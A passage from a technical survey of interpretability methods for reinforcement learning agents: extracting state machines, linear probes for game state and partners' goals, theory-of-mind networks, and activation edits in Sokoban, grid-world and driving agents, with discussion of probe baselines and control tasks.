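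Danesh and colleagues started from the unminimised machine. They collapsed long sequences of states that had no branches, which left the decision points where an observation affects what happens next. They then removed branches one at a time, sending the policy down the most frequent remaining branch instead, and kept each removal if the score held up.

In Pong, this left one decision point with three branches. The policy chose between them partly based on tiny differences in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Removing all but one branch did not change the score. In all seven Atari games tested, a pruned policy that ignored the screen did as well as the original. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves can succeed. In Lunar Lander, a less predictable task, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine and 19 of 249 in another.

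An agent in a social dilemma could also branch on its partner's behaviour without benefit, and pruning would help detect this, but the result would depend on the choice of partners. Among steady cooperators, tit-for-tat hardly ever retaliates, so removing its retaliation would barely change its score. Retaliation helps when partners adjust to it, and a test with fixed partners would miss that benefit.

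### Trained players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Some trained players need no extraction because they are already state machines. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used an evolutionary algorithm to train machines with up to sixteen states. In each of 500 generations, the algorithm kept the best 10 of 40 players and created variants of them. The researchers then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

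The sixteen-state machine averaged 2.952 points a round, just behind the winner, a lookup table based on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two moves, which averaged 2.955. Training had left two of the sixteen states unused, and a four-state machine scored 2.910, so the extra states added little.

Harper and colleagues also trained neural players, including one with five hidden units that scored 2.912. These networks had no recurrent memory. Hand-written code gave them 17 inputs, including the partner's first two moves and running totals of both players' cooperations and defections. As with Bertrand and colleagues' network, a probe would find a record of the partner only because the input contains one. Despite their paper's title, Harper and colleagues trained the players with evolutionary and particle swarm search, which compare whole strategies by their scores instead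 of making the step-by-step updates described earlier.

Taiji and Ikegami's *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998) was an early attempt to look inside a recurrent player. They trained a recurrent network to predict a partner's moves and plotted its outputs after every possible sequence of eight moves. When the partner played tit-for-tat, the points formed groups that matched the states of tit-for-tat's state machine. But the network only modelled the partner, and a separate search over possible future moves chose the player's own actions.

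No published study appears to have extracted a state machine from a recurrent agent that learned the repeated prisoner's dilemma by reinforcement learning. One reason is that many studies of the game don't need one. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) considers only policies that depend on the last round. In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), a policy amounts to five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the last round, so tit-for-tat can be read from them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) finds that some learned policies closely resemble a known family of strategies that extort an unfair share from the partner, but it does not show how the networks produce this behaviour.

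*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts state machines from recurrent reinforcement learning agents in single-agent tasks where part of the situation is hidden. Applying the same methods to the prisoner's dilemma looks straightforward for a small network, so the lack of such work is probably due more to inattention than to technical difficulty.

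### Reading a machine from the weights

*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tests whether a language model can recover a player's state machine from its network's weights alone. Each network had 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights, and played a repeated game with two actions per player. Its only inputs were the partner's last move and a flag for the first round, so it had to store anything else it needed to remember in its hidden state.

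Crayton built the networks from known state machines in three ways. A program wrote the weights of some directly, leaving the machine's structure visible in them. Others computed the same function with the hidden units shuffled, rescaled and padded. A third group learned by gradient descent to imitate the machine's moves.

A mid-sized open model from DeepSeek received each network's weights and had to write out the state machine. In 62 of 66 replies, the machine it wrote matched the network on every sequence of up to ten partner moves. Of these 62 machines, 61 were the original machine in its smallest form, apart from the numbering of the states. All 18 replies about the networks trained by gradient descent were correct. A simple search that could only query the network's behaviour recovered six of eight machines with 64 queries and all eight with 256.

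These networks were unusually favourable cases, because Crayton kept only those that matched their target machine exactly and none had learned from reward. An agent trained by reinforcement may not correspond to any small machine, as the email network shows.

Changing a machine was much harder than reading one. Crayton took networks that played optimally against a described population of partners and changed the action in one state, a fault that affected two of the 1,218 weights. The language model repaired the network in only 4 of 18 replies, and in 5 it identified the first round in which the network went wrong. Its typical patch changed one weight. The task also required the model to work out the best action, so the failures do not all come from difficulty with the weights. The sample is also small, with 18 replies about six networks. Still, describing a machine correctly did not give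 the model a reliable way to alter it, which a test of causal use requires.

### When an agent earns reward without encoding the state

All these methods look for a state machine that the network may never have learned. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) investigates whether agents learn one by hiding a known state machine in the task. In each episode, a string of symbols moves the machine from state to state. At each step, there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise, the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state.

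Because the machine is known, Allchin can measure two things separately. One is the agent's success rate divided by the best achievable rate. The other is how well a linear probe can decode the machine's true state from the network:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj),

where acc is the probe's accuracy on new episodes and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Recovery is 0 for a probe no better than that guess and 1 for a perfect one. In the earlier Coins example, with its baseline of 70 per cent, an accuracy of 72 per cent gives a recovery of 0.07 and 95 per cent gives 0.83.

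Allchin first compared two training algorithms, A2C and PPO. A2C is a simple actor-critic method like those described earlier. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates while limiting how far the policy can move. Each algorithm either gave every step full credit for the final reward or discounted the credit for earlier steps. The two tasks were parity, in which the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even, and a counter modulo 3. The probe gap in the table is acc − maj.

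| Training | Parity: share of best reward | Parity: probe gap | Modulo 3: share of best reward | Modulo 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

When Allchin trained the same type of recurrent network on the correct answers, it learned to report the state perfectly, which would give probe gaps of about 0.46 and 0.60. The network therefore has enough capacity, and the shortfalls come from learning through reward. Switching from A2C to PPO generally mattered more than changing how credit was assigned, although with discounting the switch raised the modulo 3 gap by only 0.06. Five times as much A2C training brought the modulo 3 agent close to the best reward and raised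 its probe gap to 0.34, but the parity agent stayed at the level of random play.

A probe can also recover the state from an agent that earns far less than the best reward. On a task that required a string to end in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62, but the agent achieved only 0.41 of the best reward. High reward without state recovery was rare in Allchin's largest experiment, which trained agents with PPO on 153 randomly generated machines. The state probe failed (average recovery below 0.5) on 106 machines, and agents reached 85 per cent of the best reward on only two of those.

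The failures were concentrated in permutation automata, machines in which no input sends two different states to the same next state. Allchin's probe failed on 86 of 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 other machines. The two-state strategies can be classified in the same way, by where each input sends the cooperating state (C) and the defecting state (D):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Permutation automaton? |
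|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | C → C, D → C | C → D, D → D | No |
| **Grim trigger** | C → C, D → D | C → D, D → D | No |
| **Pavlov** | C → C, D → D | C → D, D → C | Yes |

After either move by its partner, tit-for-tat's next state is the same whichever of its two states it was in. For grim trigger this is true only after a defection, and for Pavlov it is never true. Pavlov's state machine is exactly Allchin's parity machine, with the partner's defections in place of the 1s.

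Allchin's proposed explanation is that early actions receive little learning signal. In the parity task, a single random symbol after an action makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about that action. If the agent's later choices don't depend on what happened after the action, the learning signal for that action shrinks at least as fast as 0.5ˢ, where s is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, 0.5ˢ is about a thousandth. An agent that reacts to later symbols can avoid this limit.

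Reinforcement learning agents may find Pavlov harder to learn than tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but this is only an inference, since Allchin trained no agents on a repeated game. There are good reasons to doubt it. The prisoner's dilemma gives a reward every round, so the problem of assigning credit at the end of an episode may not arise, and Bertrand and colleagues' network, which received its own last move as an input, did learn Pavlov. The inference is more plausible for a network that receives only its partner's moves and has to keep the count in its hidden state.

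To test whether agents use a state that a probe can decode, Allchin edited the hidden state along the direction the probe had found, in a task that required strings to end in 101. Across five training runs, these edits produced the predicted change of action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for edits of the same size in a random direction. In two of the five runs, the edit worked no better than the random one, so an experimenter who studied a single run could have concluded either that agents use the decoded state or that they don't.

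Improving the network's observations helped more than improving the probe. Allchin added a signal to a modulo-5 counter task that revealed the state on a tenth of the steps and was noise otherwise. This raised the probe gap from 0.14 to 0.38, and to 0.47 when the network also had to predict the signal. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses one network that learns to predict and another that acts. A linear classifier decoded the task's state from the predicting network with over 99 per cent accuracy on two tasks with a four-legged robot, and with 94 per cent accuracy in a grid world that required counting.

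## Networks trained to predict other agents

Some researchers train a network to predict what other agents will do, then examine what it has encoded about them. The network is trained to forecast the agents' actions, but it may also encode something longer-lasting, such as their goals.

### Machine Theory of Mind

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network called ToMnet that predicts agents' behaviour from observations of them. ToMnet observes the whole grid but gains nothing from what happens there, and each agent is alone in its world, so the setting is not a social dilemma.

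ToMnet has three networks. The character network takes an agent's past episodes, turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum, called the character embedding, summarises how the agent tends to behave. The mental state network similarly summarises the current episode so far. The prediction network takes both summaries and the current state of the grid, and outputs the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will eventually take each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to visit. All three networks are trained together to make these predictions accurate.

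The grids were 11 by 11, with random walls and four coloured objects, and taking any object ended the episode. In one experiment the agents were planners that followed the best route, usually to a single favourite object. In another they were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which had to visit a subgoal before taking their favourite. Some of these were blind but had memory, some saw a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and some had both the window and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 such agents and was then tested on 120 new ones.

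For planners, ToMnet's two-number character embedding grouped the agents by favourite object, even when the network was trained only to predict the next action. The embedding for reinforcement learning agents needed eight numbers and showed little visible structure until the researchers penalised the amount of information it carried. Two of the numbers then separated the three kinds of agent, two more separated their favourite objects, and the other four carried no information. The embedding also split the memoryless agents into two groups the researchers had not known about, one exploring clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

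Rabinowitz and colleagues removed the summaries or exchanged them between agents to see how much each one mattered. The table gives the prediction error on new agents (lower is better).

| Summaries available to the prediction network | Next action | Objects taken | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
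| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, with another agent's character | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, with another agent's mental state | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

Guessing uniformly among the five possible actions would give an error of ln 5, or about 1.61, on the next action. ToMnet does slightly worse than that with the wrong character embedding, so its predictions depend heavily on the embedding. Swapping character embeddings also harms the prediction of which object an agent will take far more than swapping mental-state embeddings does, which is consistent with the character embedding encoding the agent's favourite object.

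The best-known result comes from a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away and a child has to say where the owner will look for it. In the grid version, the four objects sometimes changed places when an agent reached its subgoal. The researchers steered agents past their favourite object to a subgoal nearby or further off. Agents that could see the change became much less likely to turn back, while those that could not headed for the object's old position. ToMnet, whose input included every change, predicted both patterns. In ordinary mazes its predictions were less sharp, and it predicted that changes just outside an agent's view would have some effect on the agent's behaviour. When agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred each agent's range from its past behaviour.

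ToMnet's predictions were much the same when no objects had changed places during its training. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an implicit grasp of false beliefs can come simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world. A simpler explanation is that ToMnet had learned how far away an object must be before it stops affecting a given agent's next step. This explanation is hard to dismiss because a network trained without objects changing places never had to distinguish where an object is from where the agent last saw it. In a further experiment, ToMnet explicitly predicted agents' beliefs about object locations, but the researchers had supplied those beliefs as training targets.

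### Goals or compressed behaviour

The best reason to think that ToMnet represents goals is that the mazes keep changing, so knowing which object an agent prefers is more useful than knowing that it usually goes left. After watching an agent walk a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from any starting square. After watching an agent take a green object by a short route, it predicted that the agent would generally take whatever was close. ToMnet had separated an agent's preference among objects from how strongly the agent avoids long routes, and could combine the two in mazes it had not seen.

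*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) provides some evidence that networks can learn to represent goals by predicting behaviour. Its sequence model was trained on goal-directed behaviour without goal labels, yet linear probes could decode the current subgoal from the deeper layers. But the probes became less accurate after more than 100,000 training steps, so more training on prediction does not always make goals easier to decode.

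ToMnet can also encode properties of agents other than their goals. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed action probabilities, the embedding sorted the agents by how often they had taken each action. ToMnet encodes whatever improves its predictions, which for agents that plan is their favourite object. The researchers note that nothing requires it to infer a reward function.

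Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, object that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract its knowledge is. In one of their tests, an agent goes eight times to the same object in roughly the same place, and then the two objects on the grid swap positions. Infants expect the agent to go to the same object in its new place. Across the benchmark, the deep-learning models they tested did not reason as infants do. *AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark, found that a ToMnet variant did well on scenarios like those in its training but generalised poorly beyond them. A model with built-in planning did better, though it needed an accurate reconstruction of the scene. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) suggests that some of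 the gains of ToMnet's descendants may come from memorised patterns, and removes the mental state network to discourage such shortcuts.

The network can be described as representing an agent's favourite object or as compressing its behaviour. Both descriptions fit in mazes like the training ones, because encoding the favourite object is the best way to compress a planner's behaviour. They make different predictions only in unfamiliar situations, where the evidence so far favours compression.

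### Two early decoding studies

Two other studies from 2018 looked for information about other agents inside networks that were themselves playing a game. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, used a cooperative task in which three agents must cover three landmarks. Each agent's network had two hidden layers and no memory. At each of the 25 time steps, they used a linear probe to predict from one agent's hidden state which landmark another agent would occupy at the end.

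The usual training method spoiled this test because agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, the third agent took the same landmark in 99 per cent of successful episodes, so a probe could score well by always predicting that landmark. When its two partners always went to fixed landmarks, that agent succeeded 78 per cent of the time if its favourite was free, but at most 5 per cent if it was taken. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the agents' order in every episode so that agents could not rely on fixed habits.

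After shuffling, probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They did better than probes on the raw observation or the second layer. Matiisen and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents model one another's intentions, but chance is too low a baseline. If the agents head for different landmarks, as they should, each agent's own destination rules out one landmark for the others, so a probe that detected only that destination could be right half the time. The probes also beat chance at the first time step, before any agent had moved. Starting positions alone could explain this, since hidden layers can easily compute which landmark is closest to each agent, while a linear probe on raw coordinates cannot. A nonlinear probe on the observation would have been a fairer baseline. The agents had no memory, so the probes cannot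 have been reading a stored record of earlier steps.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied agents that played capture the flag in teams of two, with pixels as input. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its team-mate, and asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They used linear probes to answer the resulting 200 questions from the agents' hidden states, with an untrained network for comparison. The agents encoded the past particularly well. Varying the time is a useful step towards separating information about past events from predictions of future ones.

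One neuron was active if and only if the agent's team-mate held the flag. Early in training, this information was spread across many neurons, then became concentrated in one after around 200,000 games. But the players' screens displayed the status of the flags, so the neuron may have responded to the display rather than tracked the team-mate.

### A forecaster inside the player

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents that played Cleanup and Harvest a "model of other agents". This second recurrent network shares the agent's visual layer and learns to predict every other agent's next action from all agents' previous actions and the agent's own view.

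The agent uses these forecasts to pay itself a bonus for influencing others. It compares the forecast given the action it took with the average forecast over the actions it might have taken:

influence = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | own action) ‖ p(aⱼ) ].

Here aⱼ is agent j's next action, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the agent is equally likely to move left or right, and its partner will clean with probability 0.8 if the agent moves left and 0.2 if the agent moves right. The partner's average probability of cleaning is 0.5, and either move has an influence of about 0.19. If the partner would behave the same either way, the influence is zero.

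In Cleanup, agents with this bonus collected 392 points as a group, compared with 89 for ordinary agents and 275 for the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. In Harvest they collected 588, more than the ordinary agents' 485 but less than the inequity-averse agents' 750. Agents that trained the forecaster without receiving the bonus improved only modestly, so most of the benefit came from rewarding influence.

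The forecaster is trained only to predict other agents' next actions and has no access to their rewards. Jaques and colleagues argue that it must implicitly model others' internal states to predict accurately, but they did not probe for such states. They also acknowledge that influence is not the same as concern for others, since an agent can influence a partner by getting in its way. They suggest that a future agent could simulate how its actions affect another agent's value estimate, which would bring it closer to having a welfare variable.

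### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In more recent work, the predictor is usually part of a player rather than an outside observer. *ToMCAT* (2025) gives team members networks modelled on ToMnet. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on labelled partner intentions, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to reproduce its partner's hidden states. Because all three supply the network with a target to predict, finding a partner's intention inside these networks would show only that the training had worked.

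In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents on reward alone, without training them to predict their partners. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share the reward for making soup. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent chose which job its partner did. Linear probes for the partner's speeds were no better than a baseline at the start of an episode but improved as it went on. The probes did much worse on agents that had met the same range of partners but could not assign jobs. They did better even on agents trained with a single partner than on those agents.

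Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents come to model their partners when they can influence what the partners do. But an agent that assigns jobs well gives its partner the job that the partner does faster, so a probe may recover the partner's speed from traces of the agent's own recent instructions in its hidden state. An agent that gives no instructions has no such traces. Training a probe on the instructions alone would show how much of the difference between the two kinds of agent they explain.

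The players in Overcooked always share the goal of making soup, and neither can gain by defecting. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn about a partner's abilities from reward alone, but it doesn't show what agents learn about a partner that may defect.

### Telling a record, a forecast and a goal apart

A partner that has always defected will probably defect next, and presumably has a goal that defecting serves. A probe that identifies it as a defector could therefore be detecting its past actions, its predicted next action or its goal. To find out which, an experimenter can train a single probe to distinguish steady cooperators from steady defectors in ordinary games, fix the probe's weights, and apply it where these three variables differ. The probed agent must have encountered the signals described below during its own training, or it will not have learned what they indicate.

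Changing an agent's partner without resetting its hidden state can help show whether a probe reads a record of past behaviour or a forecast of what the partner will do. After many rounds with a defector, a signal announces a new partner, and the experimenter reads the probe before the newcomer moves. The hidden state carries over unchanged until the signal. Mon-Williams and colleagues ran a similar test, switching partners halfway through an episode. Soup production recovered, and the hidden states shifted towards those typical of the new partner. But they averaged the hidden states over the whole second half, so the shift could reflect a record of the newcomer's behaviour rather than a forecast.

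In a test with announced noise, the agent receives a signal that the game will override a steady cooperator's next move and make that partner defect. The experimenter reads the probe after the announcement and again after the move. The partner should not react to retaliation, because that reaction might also change the agent's forecast.

One test uses two partners that have different goals but act alike for a while. In Coins, one partner wants only coins of its own colour and the other wants coins of any colour. A badge shown briefly at the start identifies the partner to the agent. At first, only coins of the partner's colour appear, so neither partner can take the agent's coins. The probe must be trained on games without badges so that it cannot simply learn to detect the badge.

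| When the experimenter reads the probe | If it reads a record | If it reads a forecast | If it reads a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner announced, before its first move | Defector | Typical newcomer | Typical newcomer |
| Forced defection announced, before the move | Cooperator | Defector | Cooperator |
| Just after the forced defection | Defector | Cooperator | Cooperator |
| Two partners acting alike in Coins | Same for both | Same for both | Different |

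An agent that keeps a separate record for each partner would also have a blank record for the newcomer, so the first test can miss such a record. The forced defection would reveal it, unless the agent excludes forced moves from the record. In that case, only the reading before the move is informative, and it can't be used to distinguish such a record from a goal. The Coins test can distinguish them because neither partner has yet stolen anything. Removing the badge provides a simple control. The readings should then be the same for both partners, and any difference would mean that the agent could tell them apart by some other cue.

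Even if a probe reads differently for the two partners in Coins, this does not establish that the agent represents a partner's goal in the full sense. The agent might instead have a longer-range forecast that one partner will steal once its coins appear. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to change the decoded variable and see whether the agent's expectations shift in many situations at once.

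## Reading an agent's plans, and a partner's goal, and then changing them

A variable that can be decoded from a network is causally used only if changing it inside the network changes behaviour in the expected way. For example, if an agent uses a direction in its hidden state that represents "the partner will go left", adding that direction should make the agent act as though the partner were about to go left. Two experiments tried such edits on similar networks with the same kind of probe. The edits redirected the agent for whole episodes in one experiment but had almost no effect in the other, although the probe scored about as well in both.

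### A Sokoban agent's plans

In Sokoban, a single player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent with no built-in model of the game had learned to plan. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

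The researchers probed for two concepts, each defined for a single square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They assigned the labels after each episode based on what the agent had gone on to do, so both concepts describe the agent's own future actions.

Each probe took the 32 numbers for one square and had only 160 weights. Baseline probes took the raw observation of the same square. Other probes took a 3-by-3 patch of squares. Because most squares are labelled "never", Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of squares in that class that the probe finds with the share of its guesses of that class that are right, and macro F1 is the average over all classes. If 80 per cent of squares are "never", a probe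 that always predicts "never" has a macro F1 of only 0.18.

| Probe's input | Agent's next step onto the square | Next box push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, one square | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state, 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Observation, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the three layers. The one-square baseline is weak because it uses only what is on that square, while the network's 32 numbers also include information from neighbouring squares. The baseline's score doubles when it is given a 3-by-3 patch. A small network trained on the whole board would be a harder baseline to beat.

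The interventions are better evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had gone that way. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five trained probes or five random vectors of similar size.

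| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly well, but their success rates varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the mean was 28% and the standard deviation was 38 points, so at least one of the five vectors must have redirected the agent in more than two-thirds of the levels. Testing only one random vector could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. Perhaps almost any disturbance along a path can put the agent off it.

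In another set of 200 levels, the obvious first push traps a box out of reach. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time before moving, but suitable edits let it solve some of them. Editing the box-push concept at layer 2 worked no better here than adding random vectors, even though that concept is most decodable at layer 2 and the same kind of edit there had redirected boxes in 73 per cent of the shortcut levels. Whether an edit works can therefore depend on the situation as well as on the variable being edited.

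The main results come from one trained agent. Comparing the five probes shows how much the results vary from probe to probe, but not how much they would vary if the agent were trained again. Allchin's edits worked in some training runs and failed in others. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent of a different design and in a second game.

### A partner's hidden goal

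Cao (2026) adapted this method to two agents in a small personal project, described in the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* Both agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach goals at the top, at the ends of three corridors. Each receives its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide at a corridor's entrance, so each has a reason to infer its partner's goal from how the partner moves.

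Cao trained linear probes to predict the partner's corridor from the agent's hidden state. Their macro F1 was 0.344 at step zero, about what guessing among three corridors would give, and 0.903 by step five. The low starting score suggests that the agent's own goal does not reveal its partner's, a problem that complicated Matiisen and colleagues' study. But Cao reports no baseline probe trained on the observation. After five steps on such a small grid, the partner may be in its corridor or next to it, and its position alone could reveal its goal.

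Cao then added the probe's weight vector for a chosen corridor to the agent's hidden state, scaled to match the state's size. This shifted the agent's action probabilities slightly but did not change its route. Of the three vectors tried, only the one for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did (1.35 times as much), which is weak evidence that the agent uses the variable.

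Cao's explanation is that the policy may not use the direction that best predicts the partner's goal. The agent may store the goal across many weakly correlated numbers, which pass through further nonlinear steps before they affect an action. There are two other possible explanations. Cao appears to have made the edit at a single step, whereas Bush and colleagues repeated theirs, so the agent could have corrected the false information when it next observed its partner. The agent's own goal also largely determines which corridor it should take, so a changed belief about its partner might give it a reason to pause at the entrance but not to change its route.

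The two agents also shared one set of weights, which Cao calls a "massive confound". *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) notes that such sharing is common in multi-agent training. The partner's goal is assigned afresh in every episode, so the shared weights cannot contain it. But the partner behaves as the agent would in its place, so the network could interpret the partner's moves using what it has learned about its own. The probe might then be detecting a model of the agent's own behaviour that would be useless with a separately trained partner. Sharing weights also makes the edits hard to interpret. The direction for "my partner is going right" may overlap with the one for "I am going right", so adding it could change where the agent is heading.

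### Predictions of nearby vehicles

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on three driving networks. One was trained to copy recorded human driving, one by reinforcement learning in simulation, and one to predict the paths of several vehicles at once. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. These probes did better than probes on the raw input, mainly for simple movements such as driving straight. Before collisions, however, the probe's signal concentrated strongly near the car only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

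The researchers then edited the 128 numbers that represent one nearby vehicle in an early layer by adding the probe's direction for a chosen future position. A second probe, on a later layer, read the car's own planned path. In some scenes they moved the other vehicle's predicted position onto that path to see whether the plan would change to avoid the vehicle. In others they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan improved. The table shows how often the plan changed as intended.

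| Network | Conflict introduced | Prediction corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies human driving | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| Predicts several vehicles | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The results also depended on which response was required. The network that copies human driving changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have sped up.

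This is better evidence than Cao's that a network uses information about another agent, because the edits changed the plan suitably in about 60 per cent of cases for each network. But Jeon and colleagues measured the plan that a probe decoded, not how the car drove. They tried random labels in a few examples, but did not include a random control in their counts. A vehicle's position one second from now is closely related to its current position, so the edit may have changed where the vehicle seemed to be as well as where it seemed to be going. A driver also has to avoid nearby vehicles whatever their goals, so the study does not test whether the networks represent those goals.

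*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds a useful check, though its network only observes an agent. The researchers edit the network's representation of the agent's mental state and record which goal the network now predicts. They then put the simulated agent into the same altered state, let it choose a goal, and compare its choice with the prediction. They shuffle the goals to measure how much agreement would arise by chance.

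### Checks on the probe

An observation baseline shows how much of a probe's success comes from information already in the input. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed networks that had learned to simulate Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe on one network explained 99.94 per cent of the variance in the paddle's position, but a probe on the raw pixels explained 99.89 per cent, so the network's score is no evidence that it had computed anything. For the ball's horizontal position, the network's probe had an R² of 0.85 and the pixel probe had one of −1.31, which is far worse than always guessing the average. The ball is visible in the picture, so the pixel probe, with its thousands of inputs, had probably overfitted its training data, and a baseline that fails because of how it was trained makes the network look better than it should.

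Another useful baseline is an untrained network with the same structure, which Jaderberg and colleagues used. Even with random weights, a recurrent layer mixes its inputs and carries some of them forward, so a probe may find a partner's last move in an agent that has learned nothing. In Zhang's experiment, the untrained network scored below −1 on all four variables, so training mattered there.

A probe can also learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.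 A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task and made that accuracy much weaker evidence about the language model.

In a social dilemma, the equivalent of a word could be an individual partner. Suppose an agent in Coins plays with ten partners, five of them thieves, and a probe learns to tell the thieves from the rest. The probe might identify each partner individually and have memorised which ones steal. To check, the experimenter can give each partner a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does equally well, the experimenter needs to test the first on partners left out of its training data.

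Control tasks have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can make the control task trivial and unlike the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probed network was untrained, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. In the Coins example, a high control score might mean that the agent's hidden state clearly identifies each partner.

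A probe for theft could also take a shortcut by detecting how much of the game has passed, if thefts are more common late in the game. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in a sequence. This preserves how common each label is at each position but removes any link between the labels and individual states. All 50 probes in its main results did better than probes trained on the shuffled labels.

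*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot controllers, proposes a stricter standard than ordinary decodability. The experimenter changes one thing in the input, such as the object the robot has to pick up, and applies the same probe without retraining it. A probe that has learned to output the usual object will fail. In Cao's corridors, the equivalent would be to change the partner's goal, keep its starting position the same, and check whether the probe's output changes to match the new goal.

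### Why a failed edit does not prove disuse

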